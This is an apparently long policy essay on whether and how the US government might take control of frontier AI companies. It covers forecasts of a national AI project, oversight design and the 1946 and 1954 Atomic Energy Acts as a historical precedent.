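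Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, proposes seizing AI companies without waiting for a market crash or compensating their owners. He calls control of AI "a sovereignty question" and objects that the industry is embedding itself in the security state. Yet he would use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Seizing the companies under that law would put them under the executive's control, and Ackerman would then need a way to keep the security agencies out.

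Sitaraman and Pascal say that public AI would probably face more oversight from Congress, courts and the media than private AI does. That seems right for a laboratory that publishes its work, but it is much less clear for one that doesn't, and the national laboratories include Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons. Their plan reduces the risk of weak oversight because it would keep public systems alongside private ones, which it would regulate like utilities. Outsiders could then compare the state's models with its competitors' models, which they couldn't do under full nationalization.

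### Standards, review and time limits

Civilian agencies are not reliably more accountable than national-security ones. The Commerce Department, a civilian agency, issued the June order, and the Atomic Energy Commission was a civilian body that kept much of its work secret. The surveillance court handles intelligence matters, but its judges are independent and it now publishes some of its reasoning. In the earlier model, a law that only gives the decision to a civilian regulator may do little to reduce the harm of a takeover.

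Published standards matter because outsiders can measure a decision against them. Without them, a court can only ask whether officials had the power to act, and a rejected company cannot show that officials treated a rival better.

Independent review matters only if the reviewer can see the evidence and act in time. If the evidence is classified, the reviewers need to be judges or outside experts with clearances. Deeks suggests an expert board modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which sits within the executive branch but is meant to work independently and has access to secret material. Making sure the review happens in time is harder. Anthropic suggests that a regulator should have to ask a court for a ban, which would put the review before the decision, though an urgent case would still need a temporary order.

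Time limits force officials to come back and justify themselves. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share data about threats, had a ten-year expiry date. According to Protect Democracy, it lapsed in September 2025, and Congress took six weeks to restore it and then extended it only for short periods. The senator whose committee handles the renewal has refused to let it advance without unrelated policy changes. So an expiry date gives Congress leverage over the executive, but it can also interrupt a useful programme and let legislators block its renewal to win other concessions.

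The important choice for an order withholding a model is whether it expires by default. If it stays in force until a court or Congress ends it, the officials who issued it benefit from delay. If it lapses after, say, thirty days unless a judge extends it, they have to produce their evidence within that time to keep the order in force.

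## Forecasts of a government AI project

The lesser-evil argument depends on the forecast that governments will take control of advanced AI once they see what it can do. Since 2024, several people have predicted when this will happen, and forecasting platforms have published numerical estimates. Much of their disagreement is about what form government control would take. Some expect a single national project, run like a weapons programme, while others expect companies to stay private as officials gain more say over what the companies build and release.

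### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known forecast in June 2024, soon after he left OpenAI. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He presented this mainly as a description of what would happen, whether or not anyone liked it.

He expected superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, to follow soon after AGI, and thought a few months' lead could decide a war. He argued that no government would leave superintelligence to a start-up. He expected officials to notice late and then move very fast, as they did with Covid. In February 2020 few of them took the virus seriously, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars.

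The project he described is milder than its name suggests. He thought the military might end up employing the researchers directly, but he thought it more likely that AI companies would work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture with the government and the big cloud providers. The laboratories would agree to merge "voluntarily", a word he put in quotation marks himself. He also wanted Congress involved and suggested that the Senate confirm the project's leaders, because even the vice president had not been told about the Manhattan Project. He still expected the venture to be in effect a project of the national-security state.

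Aschenbrenner also predicted milestones along the way. By 2025 or 2026, AI would earn the big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and outperform people with doctorates at solving problems. Around 2026 or 2027, the US government would become alarmed. The cause might be a model that helped novices make biological weapons or hacked critical systems by itself, or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the laboratories. The merger would follow, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, democracies would form a coalition, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

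He had little hope for civilian regulation. He wrote that it might suit a world in which AI developed slowly, but that managing a sudden leap to superintelligence would be more like fighting a war than like pushing safety standards through a bureaucracy. Anyone who agrees has no reason to accept the lesser-evil argument, because early rules would not prevent the project and would be of little use inside it.

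### A commission's proposal and the AI 2027 scenario

Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, asked for something that sounded similar. All twelve of its members approved its *2024 Report to Congress*, dated 19 November 2024. The report's first recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress would let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defense secretary would give AI supplies a "DX Rating", which puts an order at the front of a supplier's queue.

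Neither measure would merge companies or transfer shares. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios that the project "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch (*U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025). He described the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme as contracts with industry too. Under that description, a very large procurement budget would count as a Manhattan Project for AI, so a forecast of a "Manhattan Project" is ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies which kind. The commission's recommendation is evidence that some people in Washington wanted a project, but not that one was likely.

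*AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a narrower arrangement. According to the summary in Anderson-Samways and Delaney's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (2025), the government forms a close partnership with the leading American developer by 2027 and gains control over key decisions about training and deployment. This arrangement could arrive with much less warning than Aschenbrenner's because it requires neither a merger of rival developers nor trillions of dollars from Congress.

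### Control by instalments

Soft nationalization is the main alternative to all of these. People who expect it think officials care about particular uses of AI, such as hacking and weapons design, and can control those uses without owning AI companies outright. The government can inspect laboratories, vet their customers, restrict what they deploy, direct who gets computing power, classify research, screen staff, impose security rules or buy shares. They expect officials to combine these measures as their worries grow, and to turn to outright ownership only if the combination fails. On this view, regulation gradually becomes hard to distinguish from nationalization.

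A forecast this broad is hard to get wrong, because almost any new rule seems to confirm it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written in the summer of 2026, makes it more precise by dividing the process into stages. First, the government learns what companies are doing through reports and model tests. It then attaches conditions to training runs and releases. In the third stage, the laboratories work inside the defence system, with classified development, secure facilities and government priority over their computing capacity. Formal nationalization becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs.

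The article names four events that could push Washington into the third stage or beyond:

- a model crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, especially if its own developer says that general release is unsafe;
- regulators learn of a major training run or a jump in capability too late;
- the armed forces come to depend on frontier models and demand guaranteed access to them;
- China achieves a breakthrough, or pairs frontier models with its military in a way that threatens the American lead.

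Financial trouble at an AI developer could also lead to state ownership. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who worked for several years on the technical side of a frontier laboratory, imagines a developer that can no longer pay for the computing power it has promised to buy. Its failure would hurt the cloud companies that much of the stock market depends on, so the government guarantees its debts and demands board seats and more classified work in return. Schneier and Sanders also want the state to step in after a market failure, but in the public interest and without the classified work. Forecasters who start from superintelligence tend to miss this possibility because they assume the companies will succeed.

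### What forecasters think the odds are

Anderson-Samways and Delaney held the most careful exercise so far, a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. They defined AIR-10 as a system that would make leading teams' research on AI algorithms ten times faster. They then asked how likely it is that a government-led project builds and acquires the first such system, assuming that someone in the United States builds it by the end of 2035.

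The average answer was 34 per cent, with experts averaging 40 per cent and forecasters 28 per cent. The participants' own uncertainty ranges ran on average from 11 to 61 per cent. They thought a consortium of several laboratories was the most likely form (14 per cent), followed by a contract with one company (9 per cent). They gave 4 per cent each to a government laboratory and to nationalization halfway through development, and 3 per cent to legally compelling a company.

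The organisers also showed the eleven participants 35 earlier American innovations. Government-led projects had produced 78 per cent of the megaprojects and 57 per cent of the technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, but only 23 per cent of past AI breakthroughs. A simple model that weighted all five of the organisers' categories equally gave a 59 per cent chance of a government-led project. After seeing this history, eight participants raised their estimates, mostly by small amounts. Four argued that the government would rather support private companies than replace them, and four argued that AIR-10 might arrive before a slow-moving government had organised a project.

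Participants also gave a 46 per cent chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control such a project if it happened. Multiplying the two averages gives roughly 16 per cent for a successful project under security control. That figure underestimates the chance of a security takeover, because the workshop defined a government project strictly. The government had to decide when training started and stopped, and had to acquire the finished model. An arrangement in which the White House could halt any training run but never did, or in which companies only had to hand over a copy of each dangerous model, would not count.

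Other forecasts cover different events. In October 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 20 per cent chance that the government would take control of any American AI company or project before 2029 (*Will the US government take control of any US AI company*, 2025). Traders on Kalshi, where people bet real money, put the chance of a similar event before 2030 at 37 per cent on 18 March 2026 (PredictMarketCap, 2026) and 40 per cent by June (Octagon). Only 419 contracts had changed hands in that market, so a few traders could move the price. The play-money market reproduced in Mantic's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* gave much higher odds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts and experienced forecasters considered a smaller step, a government restriction on a single release.

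| Forecast | Date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, as Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite it | 2025 | A government project develops "transformative AI" | 13% |
| Anderson-Samways and Delaney | 2025 | A US government-led project builds and acquires the first AIR-10, if the US has one by 2035 | 34% |
| Mantic | September 2025 | Soft nationalization of a frontier AI company by January 2030 | 78% |
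| Mantic | September 2025 | Hard nationalization of a frontier AI company by January 2030 | 47% |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | The US government takes control of an AI company or project before 2029 | 20% |
| PredictMarketCap (Kalshi) | March 2026 | The US government takes operational control of an AI company or project before 2030 | 37% |
| Octagon (Kalshi) | June 2026 | The same | 40% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | First half of 2026 | The US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030 | 50% |

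On these numbers, formal control is a serious possibility but not the expected outcome, and the probabilities are higher under looser definitions of control. Nobody in the table treats a project as inevitable. The forecasts cover how likely the government is to take control, but not how much early civilian regulation would change that likelihood, which is the figure the lesser-evil argument needs most.

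### Whether one project would be a good idea

Aschenbrenner thinks a single government project is the only sane option. His most concrete reason is espionage. He doubts that any private company could keep its models from Chinese intelligence, since that would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring and guarded data centres. He also argues that a chief executive in sole command of a superintelligence could overthrow the government, whereas courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American state for two centuries. Finally, he argues that competing companies find it hard to slow down, while a single project with a clear lead could use a few months of it to work on safety.

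Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, criticizes the nuclear comparison behind much of this forecasting. States could control the bomb because they could control the uranium and plutonium it needs. Anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them without limit, and research methods spread through published papers and reverse engineering even without theft. As Aschenbrenner argues, better security would protect the weights, but it would do much less to keep the methods from spreading. The lead he wants to use for safety work might therefore not last long enough.

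A merger would stop any one chief executive from controlling a frontier system, but whoever commands the project would control the only one. Aschenbrenner answers that nobody keeps the government's nuclear arsenal in check by giving private companies their own. His reply is fair if the other checks on the executive work, but they are weak in national-security matters. He calls his trust in old institutions Burkean, after the conservative thinker Edmund Burke. Dubach replies that a follower of Burke would want slower state involvement and more private firms working in parallel, because Burke held that radical changes to institutions tend to do unintended damage even when the reformers share the institutions' goals.

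A single project would also be an obvious target. Leicht's March 2025 essay discusses *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that the great powers deter one another from building destabilizing AI by threatening sabotage. Aschenbrenner expects the project to need protection against outright attack. If he is right that superintelligence would decide a war, a rival would have a strong reason to strike before the project succeeds, which would make an openly national race more dangerous.

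### Why a merger is hard to carry out

Much of Leicht's essay is about why the government might leave AI companies alone. Washington paid for the atomic bomb because nobody else would have. Investors are already funding advanced AI because models that might have military uses also sell to businesses, and competition pushes American laboratories to move quickly without government pressure. If the government took over development, investors would be less sure of their returns and might stop investing. Leicht also noted that China was catching up in many technologies that the American military ran, while the privately run AI industry still seemed to be ahead.

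Politics was also a barrier to a government project in early 2025. The technology investors and executives in President Trump's coalition wanted the government to leave their industry alone and spend less. When Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private plan to build data centres for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about its civilian uses, although it would have been an ideal occasion to announce a military project if he had been preparing one. Leicht accepted that an external shock could overcome these barriers.

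Keeping the researchers would be harder than finding the money. In jhallard's account, a leading laboratory depends on unwritten knowledge, and a handful of people can determine whether it leads the field or falls behind. Many of them are already rich, and California law lets them join a competitor at will. Meta hired top researchers for tens of millions of dollars each and still did not catch up. He imagines the government forcing Anthropic to remove safety behaviour from a model. The company complies, but work slows, three or four senior people leave within a month, investors get scared and customers gradually leave. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

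This thought experiment works best when the government coerces one company and leaves its competitors free to hire. If all the American laboratories merged, staff could no longer take the easiest option of joining a competitor, though they could still retire or go abroad. A merger would also require rivals to cooperate. Two of the workshop participants thought the rivalries would make a consortium difficult, while four thought the government would prefer one because it would not have to choose a single company.

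The Constitution also requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes. Investors value the leading developers at around 25 times their revenue, by jhallard's estimate, so a fair price would be enormous, and the owners would go to court over it. The Cairo Review lists further disputes over governance, liability, intellectual property and antitrust law that nobody could settle quickly. These problems make ownership unattractive, but they do little to discourage an official who only wants a veto over releases.

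### Whether predictions of a takeover help to cause it

When Leicht's essay appeared, many people in AI policy had moved from asking whether AI should become a national-security matter to asking how best to arrange it. He thought predictions of security control were partly responsible for this shift. When prominent people say such control is coming, other organisations rewrite their proposals to fit, and money, draft laws and attention follow. Officials then have a ready-made security policy that nobody has properly argued for.

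Leicht also pointed out that several of the people predicting a government project could gain from the prediction. A leading developer with secure facilities and close ties to the government is very hard for a start-up to displace. Defence contractors want their investors to expect large contracts, and Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, ran a company that had just won one. Safety advocates had found that Republicans did not want to regulate a commercial product but might agree to make a strategic weapon safer. Leicht suspected that other people talked of a government takeover only to say that AI would be very important.

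These incentives do not show that the forecasts were wrong, since people can benefit from making a true prediction. Leicht also acknowledged that he might be mistaken about how urgent the security stakes were. He advised anyone who thought rapid security control unwise to stop treating it as inevitable while there was still time to influence it.

Others make the same charge against campaigners who warn that AI could destroy humanity. These critics say that if the campaigners persuade Washington that AI is key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies, the government will develop it for military use, as it has done with other powerful technologies over the past century, rather than regulate it to a halt. The charge also applies to supporters of the lesser-evil argument, who have to tell officials that AI is important enough to seize. Anderson-Samways and Delaney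 also worry that overconfident talk of an American project could lead other countries to start their own.

The order of events supports the view that officials reacted to what the models could do rather than to forecasts. Between June 2024 and March 2025, officials heard Aschenbrenner's forecast, the commission's recommendation and *Superintelligence Strategy*, but then mostly moved away from tighter control. According to Dubach, the administration scrapped a major rule on exports of AI chips in May 2025, and in December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell advanced chips to China in return for a 25 per cent levy. Officials took control of a release only in June 2026, two months after Anthropic had revealed a model with alarming cyber skills.

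What a model can do is hard to separate completely from what its maker says about it, because officials learned about Mythos largely from Anthropic. The Cairo Review argues that by keeping Mythos from the general public, Anthropic conceded the main premise of state control, that some models are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. But Anthropic was making a claim about one model's abilities, and finding such abilities and hiding them would have been much worse.

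The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic in February 2026 had yet another cause, the company's refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Officials were angry because they wanted the technology and could not have it on their own terms, and they would probably have felt the same if nobody had written about a Manhattan Project for AI. Officials may have taken some of their vocabulary from the predictions and found drastic measures easier to imagine because of them, but it is much harder to find a decision that the government made because of them. Leicht himself conceded in 2025 that large enough gains in capability would make government intervention nearly unavoidable.

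### The forecasts in December 2026

Aschenbrenner has been much better at predicting technology than politics. He expected the next generation or two of models to master GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The best score was about 60 per cent when he wrote and had passed 94 per cent by May 2026, according to Dubach. The frightening demonstration also came roughly when he predicted and was of a kind he had named.

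The institutions Aschenbrenner expected have not appeared. Dubach, who last updated his scorecard in August 2026, found no merger, no trillions from Congress and no coalition of democracies. The administration's Genesis Mission of November 2025 used the language of the Manhattan Project, but it assigned the Energy Department's laboratories to work on AI for science and left the companies alone. Aschenbrenner had asked, rhetorically, whether anyone would do the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates, but the US government has since approved exports of advanced chips for data centres there.

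In December 2026 the leading American developers are still separate, privately owned and competing fiercely. Aschenbrenner's deadline runs to 2028, so he could still be right about the merger. His comparison with Boeing and Lockheed Martin is the closest part of his forecast so far. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, and its Claude became the first AI model cleared for classified networks.

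The scenario in *AI 2027* covers another year, and events so far have partly matched it. Officials now influence when companies release their strongest models, but there is much less evidence that they direct training. The relationship between the government and the companies is also less friendly than a partnership, as the Pentagon showed when it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

In 2025, Leicht correctly predicted that the government would not want to fund or own the laboratories, although officials have since discussed buying shares. However, he expected the security agencies to stay in the background for longer than they did. He had judged the military value of general-purpose models to be small compared with their economic value, which was reasonable when the defense secretary was praising them for data analysis. Fifteen months later, the government forced two of these models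 off the market because of the threat they posed to computer networks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave only a 25 per cent chance that a major government would restrict a release by 2028, and the June order came within days of the survey's close. A strict judge could still say that the event has not happened, because the question concerned a system's first public release and Anthropic had already released the models. The Kalshi and Metaculus questions are similarly hard to judge, because an official who can stop a product from reaching customers does not necessarily have "operational control" of the company.

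Soft nationalization has therefore been the most accurate forecast so far, though it was also the easiest to fulfil. On the Cairo Review's scale of stages, the United States has reached conditional permission and has begun some of the third stage through defence contracts. It did so without new legislation or a public decision to start a national project.

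## The nuclear precedent

Many forecasts of a government AI project, including Aschenbrenner's, use the atomic bomb as their model. The bomb's history is also a test of the lesser-evil argument, because in 1945 and 1946 Congress chose between two bills for controlling the new technology. War Department lawyers had drafted one, which its opponents saw as a way to keep the army in charge. The other proposed a civilian commission. Congress passed the civilian bill, but the new commission was secretive, owned almost everything in its field and built thousands of nuclear weapons.

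### Scientists kept the first secrets

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and within months many physicists saw that a bomb might be possible. Physicists themselves made the first attempt at secrecy. From February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University, urged colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back results that might help Nazi Germany. The effort failed that year, partly because of poor communication with the French group, according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of nuclear secrecy. In April 1940 an admiral told the scientists to impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, since the government would do nothing. By June they had set up a committee to review papers on fission before publication.

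This voluntary system probably did some good. American researchers withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. But a Soviet physicist noticed how little American journals were publishing about the atomic nucleus and concluded that the United States had classified the subject.

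Civilians also introduced compartmentalization, the rule that people learn only what their own task requires. The National Defense Research Committee, led by civilian scientists, adopted it to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets. The army took over the bomb project in June 1942, and General Leslie Groves, who ran what became the Manhattan Project, enforced the rule strictly. Szilard told the Senate in 1945 that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb, and that without it the bomb might have come early enough to matter before the invasion of Europe. Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, later said that such a project needed secrecy "to avoid interference", which suggests that the army also wanted to keep it secret from outsiders other than enemy spies.

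The scientists' self-regulation did not keep the army out of nuclear research, and it gave the army a system of secrecy to build on. This is only weak evidence against the lesser-evil argument, because the scientists were not trying to do that. Many of them wanted the government to take the bomb more seriously.

### The May–Johnson and McMahon bills

In May 1945, before the public knew the bomb existed, Secretary of War Henry Stimson appointed a committee to prepare a law to govern it. Two War Department lawyers, one of them a brigadier general, wrote the bill. They worked largely from a draft by Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the civilians who had run wartime research. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill in October 1945.

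The bill would have given a part-time commission control of nuclear materials, plants, patents and technical information. A full-time administrator and deputy would have run its daily business, and in some circumstances the president could have given both jobs to military officers, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. May allowed a single day of public hearings. Scientists from the project's Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories hurried to Washington to protest, and some talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown, according to TIME's *The Atomic Age*. The scientists argued that the commission would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review", because its security rules could hide the decisions that critics wanted to examine. Leicht makes much the same complaint about classified decisions on AI models.

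Some scientists, including Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer, found the bill acceptable, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. But the protests slowed the bill, and President Truman withdrew his support. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired a new Senate committee on atomic energy, introduced a substitute on 20 December. His first version gave the armed forces almost no say over the commission, and it would have left basic research free while restricting technical know-how.

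In February 1946, the public learned that Soviet agents had been spying on atomic research. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that support for civilian control fell sharply and that Truman stopped backing it. Groves persuaded Senator Arthur Vandenberg to propose a military board alongside the commission, according to the Nuclear Museum. The drafters also gave up on separating basic science from technical know-how because they could not find a workable dividing line. TIME's *The Congress* reported that senators already agreed on keeping the secret and were arguing only over whether civilians or soldiers should guard it.

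| | May–Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon's first version, December 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Part-time commission with a full-time administrator | Full-time civilian commission | Five full-time civilian commissioners |
| Military role | Officers could hold the top posts | Almost none | A liaison committee with a route to the president; an officer heads the weapons division |
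| Information | Under the commission's security rules | Basic science free, technical know-how restricted | Nearly all of it secret unless the commission releases it |

When the revised bill passed in July, the Harvard physicist Wendell Furry called it "terrible but not as bad as it might have been", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*. This history partly supports the lesser-evil argument. The law became harsher after a security scare, as the argument's third premise predicts, and the version that Congress drafted before the scare was the most open of the three. But even that version came four months after Hiroshima. Congress could not have legislated calmly before the bombing, because almost none of its members knew about the bomb.

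### What the 1946 Act did

Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946, and the Atomic Energy Commission took over from the army on 1 January 1947. The president appointed its five members with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the Atomic Energy Commission owned all fissionable material in the country, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Private owners had to give up their material in return for compensation. Moving mined uranium ore required a licence, as did any industrial use of atomic energy. Before licensing a new use, the commission had to report on it to Congress and wait ninety days.

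Congress worried about private monopoly and told the commission to refuse or restrict any licence that might help one company dominate the field. But it dealt with the problem by creating a public monopoly, so the Act is an awkward model for anyone who wants regulation without concentrated power.

The information rules in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went further than any Congress had passed before. The Act created a category called "restricted data", which covered nearly everything about making nuclear weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power. Information is normally classified only when an official decides it should be, but restricted data is "born classified", or secret from the moment someone produces it. A private researcher who had never dealt with the government could therefore make a discovery and have no right to tell anyone about it.

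Scientists had objected to the ten-year prison sentences in the May–Johnson bill, but the 1946 Act allowed the death penalty for disclosing restricted data with intent to injure the United States, if a jury recommended it. The Act also required the FBI to investigate all the commission's employees, and everyone the commission's contractors and licensees gave access to the data.

The commission used these powers against publishers and businesses. In 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on uranium centrifuges at the commission's request. When *The Progressive* refused to withhold an article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, the government won a preliminary injunction, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

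### How civilian the commission was

Congress gave the armed forces a formal role in the commission. A military officer had to lead its Division of Military Application. The commission had to consult a Military Liaison Committee of War and Navy Department representatives on anything the committee considered relevant to military uses. If the committee objected to a decision, it could appeal to the two departments' secretaries, either of whom could refer the matter to the president for a final decision.

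The commission also made the bombs. The president had to approve production at least once a year and could order the commission to hand weapons over to the armed forces. Truman left nearly all of them in the commission's custody because officials feared that the military might use them too soon. From Eisenhower's presidency onwards, the military obtained almost the whole stockpile, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Congress had not substantially changed the relevant part of the law, so the transfer resulted from a change in presidential preference.

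Accounts differ on how much the scientists achieved. The National WWII Museum says that they succeeded in their broader aims, and it credits the commission with a system of national laboratories for research on peaceful uses. It also says that restrictions on sharing scientific knowledge loosened, which is hard to reconcile with the text of the Act, since the Act kept most of the army's wartime secrecy and made it permanent. The President and the Bomb summarizes the outcome better, saying that the scientists got a civilian agency but that late changes defeated some of their other goals, including openness.

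The scientists still won worthwhile safeguards that an army-run programme might have lacked. The commission answered to Congress, its leaders could not hold other jobs, and nine civilians advised it on science. But the scientists moved an existing government programme from soldiers to civilians rather than preventing a takeover, because the army already had the bomb. The case therefore supports the weak form of the lesser-evil argument, in which regulation makes security control milder, but offers no evidence for the strong form.

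### The changes of 1954 and 1974

By the early 1950s companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, and in December 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with friendly countries. Neither was possible while nearly all the relevant information was secret. In 1954 Congress replaced the law with one that let companies own and run reactors under licence and gave more of them access to restricted data.

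The new law also changed the test for releasing information. Under the 1946 Act, the commission could publish data only if doing so would not "adversely affect" national security. The 1954 Act allowed publication unless it would create an "undue risk", which let officials weigh a small danger against a large benefit. It also required them to keep reviewing what they could release.

Much of the old system remained. Nuclear information was still born classified, and the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* kept the Military Liaison Committee. Congress also kept government ownership of all weapons-usable material, which lasted another ten years. The armed forces gained access to information along with industry, because the category of "Formerly Restricted Data" let military personnel see information about the use of nuclear weapons without a special clearance. Despite the category's name, this information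 stayed closed to the public.

The system rested on a statute, so legislators could loosen it by amending the law. That is an advantage over an executive order with classified criteria. But the pressure to loosen the system came from industry and Eisenhower's diplomacy, and it might have had the same effect on an agency under military leadership.

Another problem was that the commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and divided its work. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing civilian reactors and materials. Weapons and research went to a separate agency, which became part of the Department of Energy three years later.

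When people propose a nuclear-style regulator for AI, they usually mean one like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested an equivalent for AI. But the NRC does not oversee the making of nuclear weapons, and its most famous test, the accident at Three Mile Island, happened at a commercial power station. It can work fairly openly because another agency does the most secret work. Congress created it twenty-eight years after the law that first put civilians in charge of nuclear energy.

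An AI regulator would find it harder to divide the work this way. A power reactor and a bomb use different equipment, and usually different grades of material, but the same AI model can draft a company's letters and find flaws in a foreign network. A civilian body that licensed the model for drafting letters would also be deciding who could use it to find those flaws.

### The failure of international control

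While Congress argued over domestic control, other officials tried to put the bomb under international control. In March 1946 a group that included Oppenheimer produced the Acheson–Lilienthal Report for the State Department. The group doubted that inspections alone could stop countries from cheating, so it proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run all dangerous nuclear activities. Countries could still run power stations on fuel from the authority. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

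Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the American proposal, made it tougher. His plan of June 1946 would have removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and punished violators swiftly. It also began with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would have revealed secrets before the United States gave up anything important. Days later, Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet plan that reversed the order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and the veto would stay. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to block it.

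Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had several causes and removing one of them would probably not have saved the plan. The two countries distrusted each other, wanted incompatible things in Europe and elsewhere, and kept building their weapons programmes throughout the talks. By the middle of 1946 the American government had given up hope of a deal and was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

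Secrecy made American judgement worse. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. He based this estimate partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, so critics could not check his reasoning. He won arguments by pointing out how little his opponents knew. Yet Bush and Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. This episode is the best historical support for the claim that secret control leads to mistakes as well as abuses. The mistake also outlasted the army's control of the bomb, which suggests that secrecy did more harm than military leadership did.

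The domestic law, the 1946 Act, did not help the negotiations either. It banned exchanges with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. The ban applied even to Britain, which had merged its bomb project into the American one. Congress left room for international control by providing that an approved treaty would override any conflicting part of the Act, but no treaty followed and the ban stayed in place.

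### Danger to humanity or danger to the nation

The political scientist Nathan Sears (2023) tried to explain why such efforts so often fail. He uses the term "macrosecuritization", which Buzan and Wæver coined for securitization on behalf of something larger than one state, in this case humanity as a whole. He counts an attempt as a failure when someone with authority warns of a threat to human survival and proposes extraordinary action, but states do too little to remove the danger.

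Sears examined ten cases, including atomic energy, biological weapons, the hole in the ozone layer, climate change and AI. In the failures he found two competing accounts of the danger. One held that the technology threatened everyone, so states should restrain themselves together, and the other that a rival might get ahead, so the nation had to stay in front. Attempts failed when the great powers could not agree to put the first account ahead of the second. In 1946 the bomb could justify either creating a world authority or building more bombs, and within months American officials had settled on building more.

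The national account does not always prevail. Sears treats the cases of the ozone layer, nuclear winter, biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons as at least partial successes, but these may have been easier problems. Manufacturers could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and a nuclear power can give up biological weapons and still deter an attack. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and advanced AI has no obvious substitute.

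It is also hard to tell how much the accounts themselves matter. Officials who already distrust a rival will find the national account more convincing and cooperation more difficult, so mistrust could explain both their language and the failure to cooperate. The history of the Baruch Plan fits this explanation at least as well as it fits Sears's.

Sears's theory is more discouraging for treaties than for domestic regulation. Congress can pass an AI licensing law through ordinary politics, without the United States and China having to agree on who is in danger.

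### How far AI resembles the bomb

The largest difference is that the government had nuclear technology first. In 1946 it already owned the bombs, the factories and nearly all the knowledge, so Congress only had to decide which officials would manage them. There was no nuclear industry to buy out, and there were no customers to upset. AI developers are private companies with products in use all over the world, so a government would have to take control from them. This makes a state monopoly like that of 1946 much less likely, though it does less to prevent the kind of control that officials exercised over releases in 2026.

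Secrecy by default would also disrupt AI research far more than it disrupted atomic research. Almost all American research on atomic energy in the 1940s took place inside government projects, so a rule that made it secret from birth changed little for most researchers at first. The same rule for AI would cover the daily work of private laboratories and universities, as well as methods that are already public. It would be hard to enforce because a model's weights are easy to copy. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to fissionable material, but they have many harmless uses.

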